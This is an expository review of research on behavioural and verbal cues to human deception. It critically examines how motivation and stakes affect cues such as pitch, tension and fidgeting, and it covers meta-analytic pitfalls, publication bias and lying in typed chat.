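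The incentives have often been modest. Woodworth and colleagues, following a procedure from earlier research, told some students that the ability to lie successfully predicts success in social life, friendship and jobs such as consulting and counselling. These students later rated the importance of deceiving their partners at 5.22 on a seven-point scale, against 4.24 for students who were simply told to lie. The incentive worked, but the groups overlapped a great deal. The reported statistics imply a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, so if the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen "unmotivated" student would care more than a randomly chosen "motivated" one about a third of the time.

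The same instructions applied the pressure unevenly. Senders heard that they had to convince their partners on the topics they were lying about, but heard nothing similar about their truthful answers. If pressure makes anyone sound strained, honest or not, this incentive would strain only the lies, and judges would find them easier to spot even though lying itself did not cause the strain. The incentive should reward senders for being believed whether they are lying or telling the truth.

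People offered no incentive may still want to succeed. The strangers in Burgoon and Floyd's study had no prize to win and had only just met their partners, yet they rated successful deception at 8.04 out of 10. Students who agree to take part in an experiment often want to do well. If many of the "unmotivated" senders are already trying hard, the experiments compare high motivation with slightly higher motivation, and neither group is much like a suspect who could go to prison. It would then be very hard to use a speech about careers to test Ekman's suggestion that mild fear sharpens a liar while strong fear ruins the lie.

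Burgoon points out that experiments also tend to mix motivation with stakes, because researchers have often manipulated motivation by offering a large reward or threatening an unpleasant consequence. The 1985 experiment used attraction and the wish to please instead of prizes and punishments. To separate these influences, an experimenter would have to vary the reward and the penalty independently and ask every liar and truth teller how much they cared.

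Such an experiment would also have to be large, because it tests a difference between two differences. Suppose motivation raises the d of a cue from 0.2 to 0.4, doubling its strength. With N senders who each make one statement, divided equally among motivated lies, motivated truths, unmotivated lies and unmotivated truths, the standard error of the change in d is roughly 4/√N. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need it to be about 2.8 standard errors, so N must be

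(2.8 × 4 / 0.2)² ≈ 3,100 senders

If each sender tells one truth and one lie, and behaviour in the two statements correlates at 0.5, the required number of senders falls to about 780. Burgoon and Floyd's study had 64. By the same calculation, a study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if motivation raises d by about 0.7, seven times the size of the median cue in the 2003 inventory.

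## What the 2003 cue meta-analysis found about motivated liars

A single experiment would need hundreds or thousands of senders to show that motivation strengthens an ordinary cue. Few laboratories could recruit that many, so reviewers pool existing experiments. DePaulo and her colleagues did this in *Cues to deception* (2003) and concluded that cues were more pronounced when people were motivated to succeed. Critics of low-stakes research have relied on that conclusion ever since.

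The results for individual cues are less consistent. When senders had an incentive, liars spoke at a distinctly higher pitch than truth tellers. For several other behaviours, the difference between lies and truths stayed small and changed direction.

### Sorting the studies

DePaulo and her colleagues sorted studies by whether the senders had a special incentive to succeed, then separated identity-relevant incentives from money and other material rewards. A student counts as motivated if told that good liars have good careers or given a chance to win a few dollars. A student who tries hard only out of pride, with no incentive from the experimenter, counts as unmotivated.

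This rule is easy to apply, but it puts some motivated liars in the wrong group, which makes motivation look less important than it is. Suppose a cue has a d of 0.60 among senders who care a great deal and 0 among the rest, and that 70% of senders with an incentive care a great deal, compared with 30% of those without one. The d would then be roughly 0.42 in studies with an incentive and 0.18 in studies without one. The difference of 0.24 is less than half the true effect of caring.

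Other errors could exaggerate the importance of motivation. Most of the comparison is between studies, and laboratories that offer a prize may also question their senders harder or record their voices with better equipment.

The inventory's 1,338 estimates average only about eight for each of its 158 cues, and some cues have far more than others. Matsumoto and Wilson (2023), in *Behavioral Indicators of Deception and Associated Mental States*, quote a count by Vrij and colleagues, who found only 50 cues that at least six studies had examined. Testing whether motivation affects a cue requires several estimates from studies with an incentive and several from studies without one. If five of a cue's six estimates come from studies without an incentive, only one study covers motivated liars, and nobody can tell whether it was typical. Only 18 cues had enough estimates of both kinds to test.

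The inventory covers the face poorly. Matsumoto and Wilson point out that its facial measures were behaviors such as smiling, sneering and raised brows, which researchers had not classified as expressions of particular emotions. They also note that when the inventory appeared, no peer-reviewed study had tested whether micro expressions reveal lies. The 2003 comparison therefore can't show whether fear appears on a motivated liar's face, although fear is central to Ekman's explanation of why stakes matter.

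### Higher pitch, and several reversals

These are the main results. A positive d again means more of the behaviour in lies than in truths.

| Cue | d without an incentive | d with an incentive | Liars with an incentive, compared with truth tellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch of the voice | −0.02 | 0.59 | Higher |
| Nervousness or tension | 0.15 | 0.35 | More tense |
| Eye contact | 0.09 | −0.15 | Less |
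| Filled pauses ("um", "er") | 0.09 | −0.13 | Fewer |
| Other speech disturbances | 0.13 | −0.10 | Fewer |
| Self-fidgeting | 0.08 | −0.12 | Less |
| Length of response | −0.03 | −0.03 | Almost the same |

Pitch is the best evidence for the hypothesis in the comparison. It was useless as a cue when speakers had no incentive, but had a d of 0.59 when they did, enough for a perfectly informed judge to classify about 62% of statements correctly. Neither figure allows for later recoding of the studies or for publication bias. If the average pitch of a statement had a standard deviation of 20 hertz, motivated liars would speak about 12 hertz higher than motivated truth tellers. A stranger would find that difference hard to use, because some people have high voices whether or not they are lying.

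The other changes were much smaller. The median absolute d in the table rises from 0.09 without an incentive to 0.13 with one. Five of the seven cues changed sign, although pitch started very close to zero, so the existing differences didn't simply grow. Liars without an incentive fidgeted and stumbled over their words slightly more than truth tellers, while liars with an incentive did both slightly less.

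This doesn't fit the common expectation that a desperate liar will squirm and stammer. A judge who labelled the more fidgety speakers as liars would be right about 52% of the time when the speakers were unmotivated and about 48% when they were motivated, so the same rule would go from slightly helpful to slightly harmful. More pronounced cues therefore don't guarantee that people will catch more lies.

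Liars' attempts to control their behaviour could explain much of the pattern. A liar who is determined to look calm can keep his hands still and avoid saying "um", but he may be unable to keep his pitch down. Eye contact doesn't fit this explanation so well, because motivated liars made less of it than truth tellers. Most people believe that liars look away, and looking at someone is not difficult, so a liar who was managing his behaviour carefully should have held the listener's gaze.

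The pattern also partly agrees with Buller and Burgoon's view that liars adapt skilfully, since speech with fewer stumbles sounds more like a successful performance than an impaired one. However, in the mock-crime interviews that Burgoon and her colleagues published in 2020, deceivers used fillers more often than truth tellers did, so an interviewer would be unwise to draw any conclusion from a suspect's "ums".

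We also can't tell from d whose behaviour changed. For self-fidgeting, the gap went from 0.08 to −0.12. Perhaps the incentive led liars to suppress their movements. Or perhaps everyone fidgeted more, but truth tellers' nerves made their increase larger. If truth tellers' fidgeting rose by 0.30 standard deviations and liars' by only 0.10, the new gap would be 0.08 + 0.10 − 0.30, which is also −0.12. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need the average fidgeting of liars and truth tellers, both with and without the incentive.

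### The trap in the figures for tension

Tension was a statistically significant cue when senders had an incentive and not when they had none, but it was not among the five cues that differed significantly between the two conditions. The 2003 results therefore don't establish that motivation makes liars more tense relative to truth tellers.

Matsumoto and Wilson approvingly quote a passage by Frank and Svetieva (2012) that makes this mistake. Frank and Svetieva give the effect sizes under high motivation as 0.35 for tension and 0.59 for pitch, call those under low motivation "statistically 0", and conclude that effect sizes rise as studies come closer to the high stakes of forensic work. But the low-motivation value for tension was 0.15. Calling it statistically zero means only that the data were consistent with zero, and unless the margin of error was narrow, they were also consistent with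 0.25.

One estimate can differ significantly from zero and another not, even when the two don't differ significantly from each other. *Banishing "Black/White Thinking"* illustrates this with invented figures from a well-known article by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern. Drug A lengthens the time that sick mice can stay on a rotating rod by 25 seconds and drug B lengthens it by 10 seconds, each with a standard error of 10. Drug A's effect is significant, and drug B's is far from significant. But the difference between the drugs is 15 seconds, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14. If the drugs were equally good, a difference at least this large relative to its error would turn up by chance more than a quarter of the time.

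The same thing can happen with tension. Suppose the two values, 0.35 and 0.15, each had a standard error of 0.09. Then 0.35 would be almost four standard errors above zero and clearly significant, while 0.15 would be 1.7 standard errors above and just miss the usual threshold of 1.96. The difference between them, 0.20, would have a standard error of about 0.13, so it would be only 1.6 standard errors from zero and not significant.

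*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* describes the error as very common. In *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, Gelman complains that he came across it twice within a couple of weeks, in a leading political scientist's talk and a psychologist's paper. The error is especially easy to make when a meta-analysis prints two columns side by side and marks the significant values, because readers compare the marks.

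The best single estimate is that the tension cue more than doubled with motivation, from 0.15 to 0.35. That increase of 0.20 is as large as the change in self-fidgeting. The 2003 data are too imprecise to distinguish a real increase in tension from chance, but they don't show that motivation leaves tension unchanged.

A second problem with Frank and Svetieva's passage is that it compares different cues. It gives overall values of 0.27 for nervousness and 0.26 for tension in the voice, but motivated values for nervousness and pitch. Tension and pitch are separate cues in the inventory, since a voice can sound strained without being high. The jump from 0.26 for tension to 0.59 for pitch therefore partly reflects the change of cue.

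The five significant differences do give some support to their broader conclusion. If motivation had no effect on any of the 18 cues, and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, we would expect about one significant difference. Five is well above that, although the tests were not independent, because one experiment often measured several cues in the same people. Motivation, or something that tends to accompany it, probably did change how liars and truth tellers differed. But this doesn't show that cues in general get stronger as the stakes rise, since several changed sign without getting much larger.

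### Reputation and money

The results agree with the prediction that identity-relevant incentives matter more than material ones. In studies with identity-relevant incentives, liars spoke at a higher pitch (d = 0.67), took longer to start answering (d = 0.36) and left more silence in their answers (d = 0.38). Studies that offered money or another material reward found almost no differences between lies and truths.

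Each of the two timing cues is strong enough to classify about 57% of statements correctly. They fit the idea that a liar who fears looking incompetent prepares each sentence too carefully. They may also help to explain why motivated liars used fewer "ums", since someone who suppresses an "um" still needs time to think, and a listener hears that time as silence. This is speculative, because the figures for filled and silent pauses come from partly different sets of studies. But it is a good reason to count the two separately, because fewer "ums" and more silence could easily cancel out in a single measure of hesitation.

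The value of 0.67 for pitch comes from only three estimates, two of them from the same research. *Pitch changes during attempted deception* (Streeter, 1977) found that the average pitch of 32 male college students was higher when they lied. The two estimates are likely to share an interview procedure, a recording method and a population of young men. If that procedure happened to make the liars unusually nervous, both estimates would be too high, with only one other estimate to balance them.

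If a fourth study with the same weight as each of the others found no difference in pitch, the average would fall from 0.67 to 0.50, which would still be a strong cue by the standards of this literature. The finding that pitch rises in lies told for the sake of reputation is therefore unlikely to disappear, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the figure may not hold for women.

The contrast with money deserves more suspicion. As with the figures for tension, a cue can easily be significant in one set of studies and not in another when the true effects are similar, so a significant result for identity and a nonsignificant one for money don't show that the two incentives differ. And if the cash prizes were small, the lack of significant cues is weak evidence about how people behave when they lie to keep a house or a pension.

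### Lies about wrongdoing

The strongest result for tension comes from a different comparison, in which DePaulo and her colleagues separated lies about transgressions, such as cheating or stealing, from lies about other things. Tension had a d of 0.51 in lies about transgressions and 0.09 in the rest. Using tension alone, a perfectly informed judge could correctly classify about 60% of lies about transgressions and about 52% of other lies.

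Stakes, guilt or both could explain this, since people who hide wrongdoing usually have something to lose and something to feel guilty about. A student who has cheated on a test may be ashamed of the cheating, uneasy about the lie and worried about punishment. An observer can't tell which of these feelings is making the student tense.

The subject of the lie can also produce what looks like an effect of incentives. Suppose that an incentive has no effect at all on tension, and that d is 0.51 for every lie about a transgression and 0.09 for every other lie. Suppose also that 60% of the studies with an incentive concern transgressions, against 15% of the studies without one. The averages would be

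with an incentive: 0.60 × 0.51 + 0.40 × 0.09 = 0.34

without an incentive: 0.15 × 0.51 + 0.85 × 0.09 = 0.15

These are almost exactly the values that DePaulo and her colleagues found, 0.35 and 0.15. The percentages are invented, so the match shows only that the published averages would look the same even if incentives had no effect on tension. To test for an effect, a reviewer would need to compare studies with and without incentives separately for each kind of lie, which is rarely possible with so few estimates per cue.

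The reverse explanation works less well. If tension depended only on incentives, with values of 0.35 and 0.15, no mixture of the two could average as high as 0.51 or as low as 0.09. Sampling error might account for some of the discrepancy. Hiding a transgression may also involve higher stakes than a typical laboratory incentive. A student who really has cheated, for example, may face a disciplinary hearing. Sorting studies by what the experimenter offered would then miss most of what the liars feared.

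A more basic problem is that many studies of transgressions compare guilty people who lie with innocent people who tell the truth, so the two groups differ in what they did as well as what they said. If guilt about a theft makes people tense, a thief who confesses should be tense too, and tension would be a cue to theft rather than to lying. To separate the effects of lying from those of the transgression, an experimenter would need both guilty and innocent people who confess, and both guilty and innocent people who deny the act. An innocent person might falsely confess to protect a friend. This confusion matters a great deal to a theory about lying, though it might not bother police officers, who want to know who committed the crime.

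Matsumoto and Wilson address a related concern, that innocent people also feel stress in a serious interview. In two mock-crime experiments that Matsumoto ran with Hwang, both liars and truth tellers reported stronger emotions than usual. Matsumoto and Wilson argue that if both groups feel stress, stress can't explain the differences in how they behave. This follows only if both groups feel equally stressed. One of the experiments found no difference between the groups in how much their emotions rose, but the other found a difference.

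They also recommend having the same person lie on some questions and tell the truth on others. This removes stable differences between people, such as a naturally high voice or a habit of fidgeting, but not the effect of the topic. A thief usually lies about the theft and tells the truth about something harmless, so the questions that draw lies are also the more frightening ones. The design would be much stronger if each person also had to answer truthfully some questions that felt just as threatening.

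### Moving a lie detector from one condition to the other

Because several cues changed direction, a method for detecting lies could work on one kind of liar and fail on another. This matters most for methods that combine cues. Matsumoto and Wilson argue that reviewers who examine behaviours one at a time underestimate how much they reveal together, and they cite a 1985 study by Pennebaker and Chew that used several channels to classify 85% of statements correctly. They acknowledge that equations for combining cues are usually tuned to one set of data and may do worse on another. If the liars in the new data are more motivated, the equation may even weight some cues in the wrong direction.

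The 2003 values allow a rough calculation of the damage. Imagine a detector that measures each cue in standard deviations, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. If the cues are independent and vary equally among lies and truths, the distance between the average score for lies and the average score for truths, in standard deviations of the score, is

separation = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …) / √(w₁² + w₂² + …)

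where w is the weight on a cue and d is that cue's effect size in the lies that the detector has to judge. With the cut-off halfway between the two averages, accuracy is Φ(separation/2), as it was for a single cue. Under these assumptions, the best weights are the d values themselves.

We can try this with the seven cues in the earlier table, first setting the weights to the values without an incentive. When the detector judges unmotivated lies, the separation is the square root of the sum of the squared values, or 0.25, and the accuracy is 55%.

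Then we use the same weights on motivated lies. Each cue now contributes its old value times its new one:

| Cue | Old weight × new d |
|---|---|
| Pitch | −0.0118 |
| Tension | +0.0525 |
| Eye contact | −0.0135 |
| Filled pauses | −0.0117 |
| Other speech disturbances | −0.0130 |
| Self-fidgeting | −0.0096 |
| Length of response | +0.0009 |
| Total | −0.0062 |

Tension still indicates lying, which helps the detector, but the five negative contributions outweigh it, so accuracy is slightly below 50%. The detector treats stumbling and fidgeting as signs of lying when, among these senders, they are very weak signs of honesty. It also gives almost no weight to pitch, the behaviour that would have helped most.

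When we refit the weights to the values with an incentive, accuracy rises to 64%. The motivated lies were easier to detect, but only for a detector with weights fitted to those values.

The published comparison lists values for 13 cues in both conditions, and using all of them gives a similar picture:

| Weights | Lies judged | Accuracy with 7 cues | Accuracy with 13 cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to unmotivated lies | Unmotivated | 55% | 56% |
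| Fitted to unmotivated lies | Motivated | Just under 50% | 51% |
| Refitted to motivated lies | Motivated | 64% | 65% |
| Refitted, without pitch | Motivated | 59% | 60% |

Pitch accounts for much of the improvement from refitting, but not all of it. A seven-cue detector with weights fitted to motivated lies would do just as poorly on unmotivated ones, getting slightly under half of them right.

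A detector that measured only tension would correctly classify 53% of statements made without an incentive and 57% of those made with one. It would do slightly worse than the seven-cue detector on the lies that the larger detector was built for, but clearly better on the others, because tension is a sign of lying in both conditions. For a detector built in one setting and used in another, a cue that keeps the same direction may be more useful than several that improve accuracy in the first setting.

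This example illustrates how cues that change direction can make a detector fail, but it is not a finding about any real detector. It assumes that the 13 behaviours are independent, which is certainly wrong, and nobody measured all of them in the same people. A tense speaker is likely to have a higher voice, so pitch and tension carry some of the same information. If the two had a correlation of 0.5 among both liars and truth tellers, adding tension to pitch would raise the separation for motivated lies only from 0.590 to 0.593. The 65% is therefore probably too high.

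The calculation also treats every published value as exact. With 13 cues, small errors add up because squaring makes them all positive. If every true d were zero and each estimate had a standard error of 0.08, the formula would still typically give an accuracy of about 56%, the same figure as for unmotivated lies. Weights based only on those errors would not help detect a new set of lies, so accuracy would fall to around 50% even if motivation had changed nothing. Errors of that size could not produce a pitch value of 0.59, but they could produce several of the smaller reversals.

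## Whether those cue differences hold up

The psychologists Siegfried Sporer and Barbara Schwandt later tested the effect of motivation again in two meta-analyses, one of the voice and one of visible behaviour. Both drew on much of the same research as the 2003 inventory, so agreement with it would be weaker support than agreement from new experiments. Disagreement would be more informative, because it would mean that a result depends on how reviewers choose and sort the studies.

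### A stricter definition of motivation

*Moderators of nonverbal indicators of deception* (Sporer and Schwandt, 2007) combined 54 tests from 41 articles on visible behaviour. Sporer and Schwandt counted small payments as low motivation, whereas DePaulo and her colleagues had counted any special reward as an incentive. Studies that offered money had shown almost no differences between lies and truths, so moving the small payments out of the motivated group should have sharpened the contrast and favoured the motivational impairment hypothesis.

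Smiling was the only behaviour whose correlation with lying differed significantly between low and high motivation. The correlation was −0.075 (d of about −0.15) when motivation was low and 0.033 (d of about 0.07) when it was high. Liars with little at stake smiled slightly less than truth tellers, and highly motivated liars smiled slightly more. A perfectly informed judge who counted smiles would be right 53% of the time when motivation was low and 51% when it was high, so smiling was a nearly useless cue at low motivation and an even weaker one at high motivation.

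A liar who badly wants to be believed may well control their expression by putting on a smile, but a simple count of smiles can't separate forced ones from real ones. Matsumoto and Wilson cite a 1988 study by Ekman and colleagues in which different types of smile distinguished lies from truths. If motivated liars replace real smiles with forced ones, the total could stay the same while their expressions still reveal a good deal. The result could also be due to chance. With ten independent comparisons and no real effects, there is a 40% probability that at least one will be significant.

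The largest figure is for hand movements, which had a correlation of −0.204 with lying under high motivation (a d of about −0.42), enough to classify 58% of statements correctly. However, it comes from only three tests, and the difference between high and low motivation was not significant. The 2003 results for tension had the same problem. Sporer and Schwandt found that liars generally moved their hands less than truth tellers, so some of the stillness is probably unrelated to motivation.

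The direction agrees with the 2003 result for self-fidgeting, which was also lower among motivated liars. The 2003 finding on eye contact had less support. Sporer and Schwandt found no evidence that liars avoid eye contact, and the relation between eye contact and lying did not differ significantly between low and high motivation.

### The voice

Sporer and Schwandt's earlier meta-analysis, *Paraverbal indicators of deception* (2006), examined nine speech behaviours. Liars spoke at a higher pitch, took longer to start answering, made more speech errors and gave shorter messages. All four differences were reliable when every study counted equally, but only two remained reliable when larger studies counted for more.

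That discrepancy is a reason for caution, because an effect that shrinks when large studies get more weight must have been bigger in the small ones. The small studies may have used more revealing interviews. But small studies also produce more erratic results, and if researchers publish mainly the striking ones, the published small studies will exaggerate the effect.

Most of the results varied more from study to study than chance would explain. Sporer and Schwandt checked whether the variation depended on the content of the lie, preparation, motivation, whether the lie was sanctioned, the experimental design or the way researchers measured the behaviour. They found that many of the relationships varied with these conditions, so motivation seems to matter for some vocal cues. But testing six conditions on nine behaviours would mean 54 comparisons, and two or three would be significant by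 chance.

They thought that the findings fit best with a working-memory model, in which liars hesitate and stumble because they have to make up a story while keeping the truth in mind. This could explain why liars answer slowly even if they don't fear getting caught. It explains a higher pitch less easily, and pitch was the cue that changed most with motivation in the 2003 results.

A later experiment suggests that pitch may rise even in lies that matter little to the speaker. *Vocal pitch production during lying* reports interviews in which 39 university students gave true and false opinions on common social issues. Their pitch rose when they lied. Those who believed that liars' pitch rises spoke at a significantly higher pitch in their lies than in their truths. They may have noticed this in their own voices, or the expectation may have made them tense. In either case, a comparison of incentives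 can also miss differences in what speakers believe about lying.

### How a weak cue can look strong

Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, argues that many published cues are greatly exaggerated because of publication bias, small numbers of estimates and low statistical power, which is a study's chance of detecting an effect that really exists. He examined data from the cue literature and ran Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer generates many imaginary studies from known true effects, so that a researcher can compare what the published studies would seem to show with those effects. He concluded that the literature is too uninformative to tell whether any given cue is real or a false positive.

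The main problem is that significant results from small studies can greatly exaggerate the true difference. Suppose each study compares 20 liars with 20 truth tellers. The standard error of d is then √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.32, so d has to reach about 0.62 to be significant. If the true d is 0.20, only about 9% of studies will find a significant difference, and those will all report at least three times the true value.

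The next table gives the average published d under three publishing rules. In the middle column, journals publish every significant result in the expected direction and one in five of the rest.

| True d | Everything published | One in five of the rest published | Only significant results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
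| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

In the last column, a cue with a true d of 0 looks almost as strong as one with a true d of 0.40. The rule used in that column is too extreme to describe the cue literature, since the 2003 inventory contains plenty of null results. The rule in the middle column is milder, but it still doubles the apparent size of a typical cue.

Having few estimates can mislead reviewers even if researchers publish everything. If fifty useless cues were each measured in three studies of this size, their averages would scatter around zero, and the highest would typically be about 0.41. With thirty studies per cue, the highest would typically be about 0.13. The cues at the top of a long list, which are the most likely to attract attention, will therefore tend to be the ones that researchers have studied least.

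This may help explain why individual experiments and meta-analyses reach different conclusions about cues, a puzzle that Levine (2018) discusses. An experimenter who measures ten behaviours will often find one that seems to distinguish liars from truth-tellers. The next experimenter finds a different one, and both publish. When a reviewer averages the experiments, most of these differences shrink.

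### Six estimates for pitch, and three

The 2003 value for pitch among senders with an incentive, 0.59, is based on six estimates. If each came from a study with 20 liars and 20 truth tellers, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.34 to 0.84. The value for identity-relevant incentives, 0.67, is based on three estimates, and with studies of the same size its interval would be about 0.31 to 1.03. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for either figure, though the second could easily be twice the true value.

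Unpublished studies are a bigger threat. It would take 27 unpublished studies of the same size, each with a d of exactly zero for pitch, to make the result for all incentives nonsignificant, but only eight for identity-relevant incentives. Two of the three identity estimates come from Streeter's research, and if we counted those as one, three unpublished studies would be enough. Even fewer might be enough, because some unpublished studies may have found that liars' pitch fell.

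One good argument against blaming publication bias for the whole pattern is that the value for senders without an incentive was −0.02. If journals had suppressed weak pitch results in general, that value should have been too high as well. The bias would have had to affect mainly the results for motivated senders. That is possible, because a rise in pitch only under pressure is an interesting result, and it gives researchers a reason to report the null result beside it. An experiment in which pitch never rose would be much harder to publish.

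Pitch probably rises in motivated lies, but by a d of less than 0.59. In the middle column of the table, a true d of 0.40 would be published as 0.60. If the bias were about that strong, pitch would still be a better cue than most, and a perfectly informed judge could use it to classify about 58% of statements correctly. The evidence for a special effect of identity is much weaker, because just a few missing studies could overturn it.

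### A cue that survives correction

Some differences between lying and telling the truth are large enough to hold up under this kind of scrutiny. *Lying takes time* combined 114 studies, with 3,307 participants, that measured response times by computer. People took longer to lie than to tell the truth, with a d of 1.05 (95% CI 0.93 to 1.17) even after correction for publication bias. The studies averaged only 29 participants each, so a literature can be informative even when its samples are small.

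These tasks differ from an interview in ways that help explain the large effect. The computer times each response precisely, and participants usually answer many short questions, so random variation averages out. A suspect's pause before one difficult question gives an observer far less evidence.

The difference was smaller, though still large, in studies that told participants to avoid detection. The motivational impairment hypothesis might lead us to expect a larger difference, since that instruction is close to an incentive to lie well. Perhaps people who were trying to beat the test sped up their lies or slowed down their truthful answers. The comparison is between studies, so the instruction may not be the cause, but the result suggests that people can weaken even a strong cue when they know what to control.

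### The case for studying higher stakes

Researchers who expect cues to grow with the stakes, such as Frank and Svetieva, think that most of this literature studied the wrong lies, and that analysing trivial lies more carefully can't reveal much about serious ones. Matsumoto and Wilson add that few if any studies in the 2003 inventory had people lie about a memory or a malicious intention to someone who would judge the statement, with consequences if they failed. Matsumoto and Wilson both list an affiliation with Humintell, a company that sells training in reading behaviour, which gives them a commercial interest in the answer but doesn't make their argument wrong.

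Their best evidence concerns the face. They cite several later studies that measured expressions of particular emotions when the stakes were moderate or high, and they report that these expressions always distinguished liars from truth tellers. The 2003 inventory barely covered such expressions, so its weak results for the face don't contradict the later studies.

However, these studies both raised the stakes and measured the face in more detail. To find out whether the stakes mattered, researchers would have to apply the same measurements to low-stakes lies. If fearful expressions had a d of 0.40 in both settings, that would show that the older studies had measured the wrong thing and that motivation did not explain the difference in results.

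Another problem with the evidence on micro expressions is that researchers have used different time limits to define them. Earlier researchers looked for expressions lasting about a twenty-fifth of a second, with equivocal results. Matsumoto and Hwang questioned that limit and tried four others, from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, in brief interviews modelled on a security checkpoint. Expressions shorter than 0.2 seconds were very rare. It was reasonable to check a limit that nobody had verified, but half a second is more than twelve times as long as the original. Trying several limits also raises the chance of a false positive, so the one that works best needs testing on new people.

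Farley (2024), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Innovations in Nonverbal Deception Research*, is also optimistic about high-stakes studies that combine several cues. She says researchers have neglected the voice and points to vocal cues in the 2003 inventory with effects between 0.21 and 0.55. The voice does deserve more study, but Luke thinks the effects reported in that literature are inflated, so new experiments may well find smaller ones.

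Farley describes some newer work that doesn't rely on an observer counting a few movements, as older studies did. One team used machine learning to analyse recordings of body movements and found that the arms and upper body were more useful than the legs and feet for separating lies from truths. This is the reverse of what we would expect from Ekman and Friesen's theory of leakage. In another experiment, negative expressions that conflicted with a person's words separated liars from truth tellers better when rapport had been established in the interview. Interviewees could earn up to $30 for lying successfully, while those who failed got nothing and had to write an essay for 15 minutes. Since they all faced the same incentive, the result doesn't show whether a larger or smaller one would have changed their expressions.

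Farley also describes the case of Aaron Quinn, whose girlfriend, Denise Huskins, was kidnapped from their home in California in 2015. Quinn had every reason to want to be believed, but he delayed reporting the crime, and showing little emotion under interrogation counted against him. The couple could not convince the police that the kidnapping had happened, but the kidnapper later confessed.

A meta-analysis could address the dispute by coding how much both liars and truth tellers had at stake and comparing the same cue across levels of stakes. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021) tested motivation in *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity* and found that it made no difference to their results, but they studied what people say rather than how they look or sound.

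## Whether motivated liars give less away in words

The motivational impairment hypothesis predicts that wanting to succeed helps liars when a judge has only their words. People judge words alone when they read witness statements, text messages or the output of an AI system. Most studies of motivation have concentrated on faces, bodies and voices, so far fewer have tested this prediction.

The prediction could mean that motivated liars are better at convincing readers, or that their lies differ less from truths in ways a coder or a computer can measure. The first claim can be true when the second is false. For example, a liar might pad an alibi with vivid detail because detail sounds honest. Readers may well believe it, but if truth tellers seldom write so much, a program that counts words will catch the lie more easily.

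### Time to plan and a chance to edit

People can choose their words in advance, and when they write, they can also change them before anyone reads them. Someone who types "I was with my sister" can remember that she is abroad and delete the sentence, but a speaker would have to correct it aloud. Typed conversations also give a liar much more time to think. Woodworth and colleagues cite earlier research in which such conversations lasted four or five times as long as similar ones face to face.

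Liars seem to use the chance to edit their answers when they type them. *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues* (Hauch, 2015) describes an experiment in which Derrick and colleagues secretly recorded what people deleted and revised while typing answers to a computer interviewer. Liars made slightly more edits than truth tellers (d = 0.12).

However, writing is slower and less practised than speaking, so it may use up working memory that a liar needs for the story. Hauch therefore expected some differences between lies and truths to be larger in writing. Her pooled results were mixed. Lies were shorter than truths, and the difference was larger when people spoke (d = −0.26) than when they typed (d = −0.10), as we would expect if typing helps liars. But typed lies contained more emotion words than typed truths (d = 0.44), while spoken lies and truths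 hardly differed (d = 0.04).

Editing also removes only what the writer notices. A liar can easily spot a contradiction, but few people know how often they write "because" or "I". Editing might therefore make a lie more convincing but leave many of its measurable cues in place.

### Motivated liars in typed chat

In 2005 Woodworth and colleagues compared motivated and unmotivated liars in typed chat and face to face. They had 74 same-sex pairs of students who didn't know each other discuss the same kinds of topic as in Burgoon and Floyd's study. One member of each pair, the sender, had about five minutes to prepare, then lied on two topics and told the truth on two. The researchers motivated half of the senders by telling them that skill at lying predicts social and professional success. In the chat condition, senders typed each message in a private window and could edit it before sending.

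The partners did not know that anyone had instructions to lie. Afterwards they reviewed a video or transcript of the conversation, learned that the sender might have lied, and rated the sender's truthfulness on each topic from 0 to 10. As in Burgoon and Floyd's study, the partner's error was the difference between the partner's rating and the sender's own.

The incentive affected this error differently in the two settings (F(1,66) = 5.21, p about 0.03). In chat, partners made significantly larger errors when senders were motivated, but face to face the incentive made no significant difference.

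Woodworth and colleagues plotted the four group averages without printing the numbers, but we can reconstruct them if we assume groups of equal size. Let x be the increase in error that the incentive produced in chat, and y the increase face to face. Overall, the average error was 3.98 with the incentive and 3.57 without it, a difference of 0.41, so x + y = 0.82. The F statistic for the overall effect of motivation was 2.10, and the ratio of the two F statistics gives

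x − y = 0.82 × √(5.21 / 2.10) = 1.29

So x is about 1.06 and y is about −0.24. The next table combines these results with the partners' ratings of truths and lies. The rating gap is the average difference between the truth and lie ratings, divided by how much that difference varied from pair to pair.

| Setting | Incentive | Average error (0–10) | Rating gap between truths and lies |
|---|---|---|---|
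| Face to face | No | 4.05 | 0.24 |
| Face to face | Yes | 3.81 | 0.85 |
| Chat | No | 3.09 | 0.67 |
| Chat | Yes | 4.15 | 0.04 |

The rating gaps show the crossover the hypothesis predicts. When senders had an incentive, partners who could see them distinguished lies from truths better, and partners who could only read their words could not distinguish them at all. The test for this pattern gave F(1,66) = 4.23, which corresponds to a p of about 0.04, although the paper prints "p < .01".

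The evidence for each half of the crossover is weaker. Woodworth and colleagues report that the gap face to face was significant for motivated senders but not for unmotivated ones, and that in chat it was significant only for unmotivated senders. As with the 2003 figures for tension, this does not show that the gaps differed from each other. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the difference between the two groups' gaps is a little under two standard errors from zero in each medium. The errors support an effect more firmly in chat, but not face to face.

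Woodworth and colleagues call the result in chat a motivational enhancement effect. Woodworth told UBC, his university, that when people communicate by computer "the exact opposite occurs" to what happens face to face. But motivated liars in chat did only about as well as unmotivated liars face to face, with their partners' errors averaging 4.15 and 4.05. Partners judged unmotivated liars in chat more accurately than any other group. The incentive may have helped people who would otherwise have lied carelessly in chat, without making them better than an ordinary liar face to face.

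*Deception, Detection, Demeanor, and Truth Bias in Face-to-Face and Computer-Mediated Communication* reports an ultimatum game in which one player received money to divide and could deceive the other about the amount. Recipients detected lies better in text chat than face to face. When the other player's manner seemed dishonest, recipients became more suspicious and judged truths less accurately. Text chat can therefore help a judge by removing misleading impressions from the face and voice.

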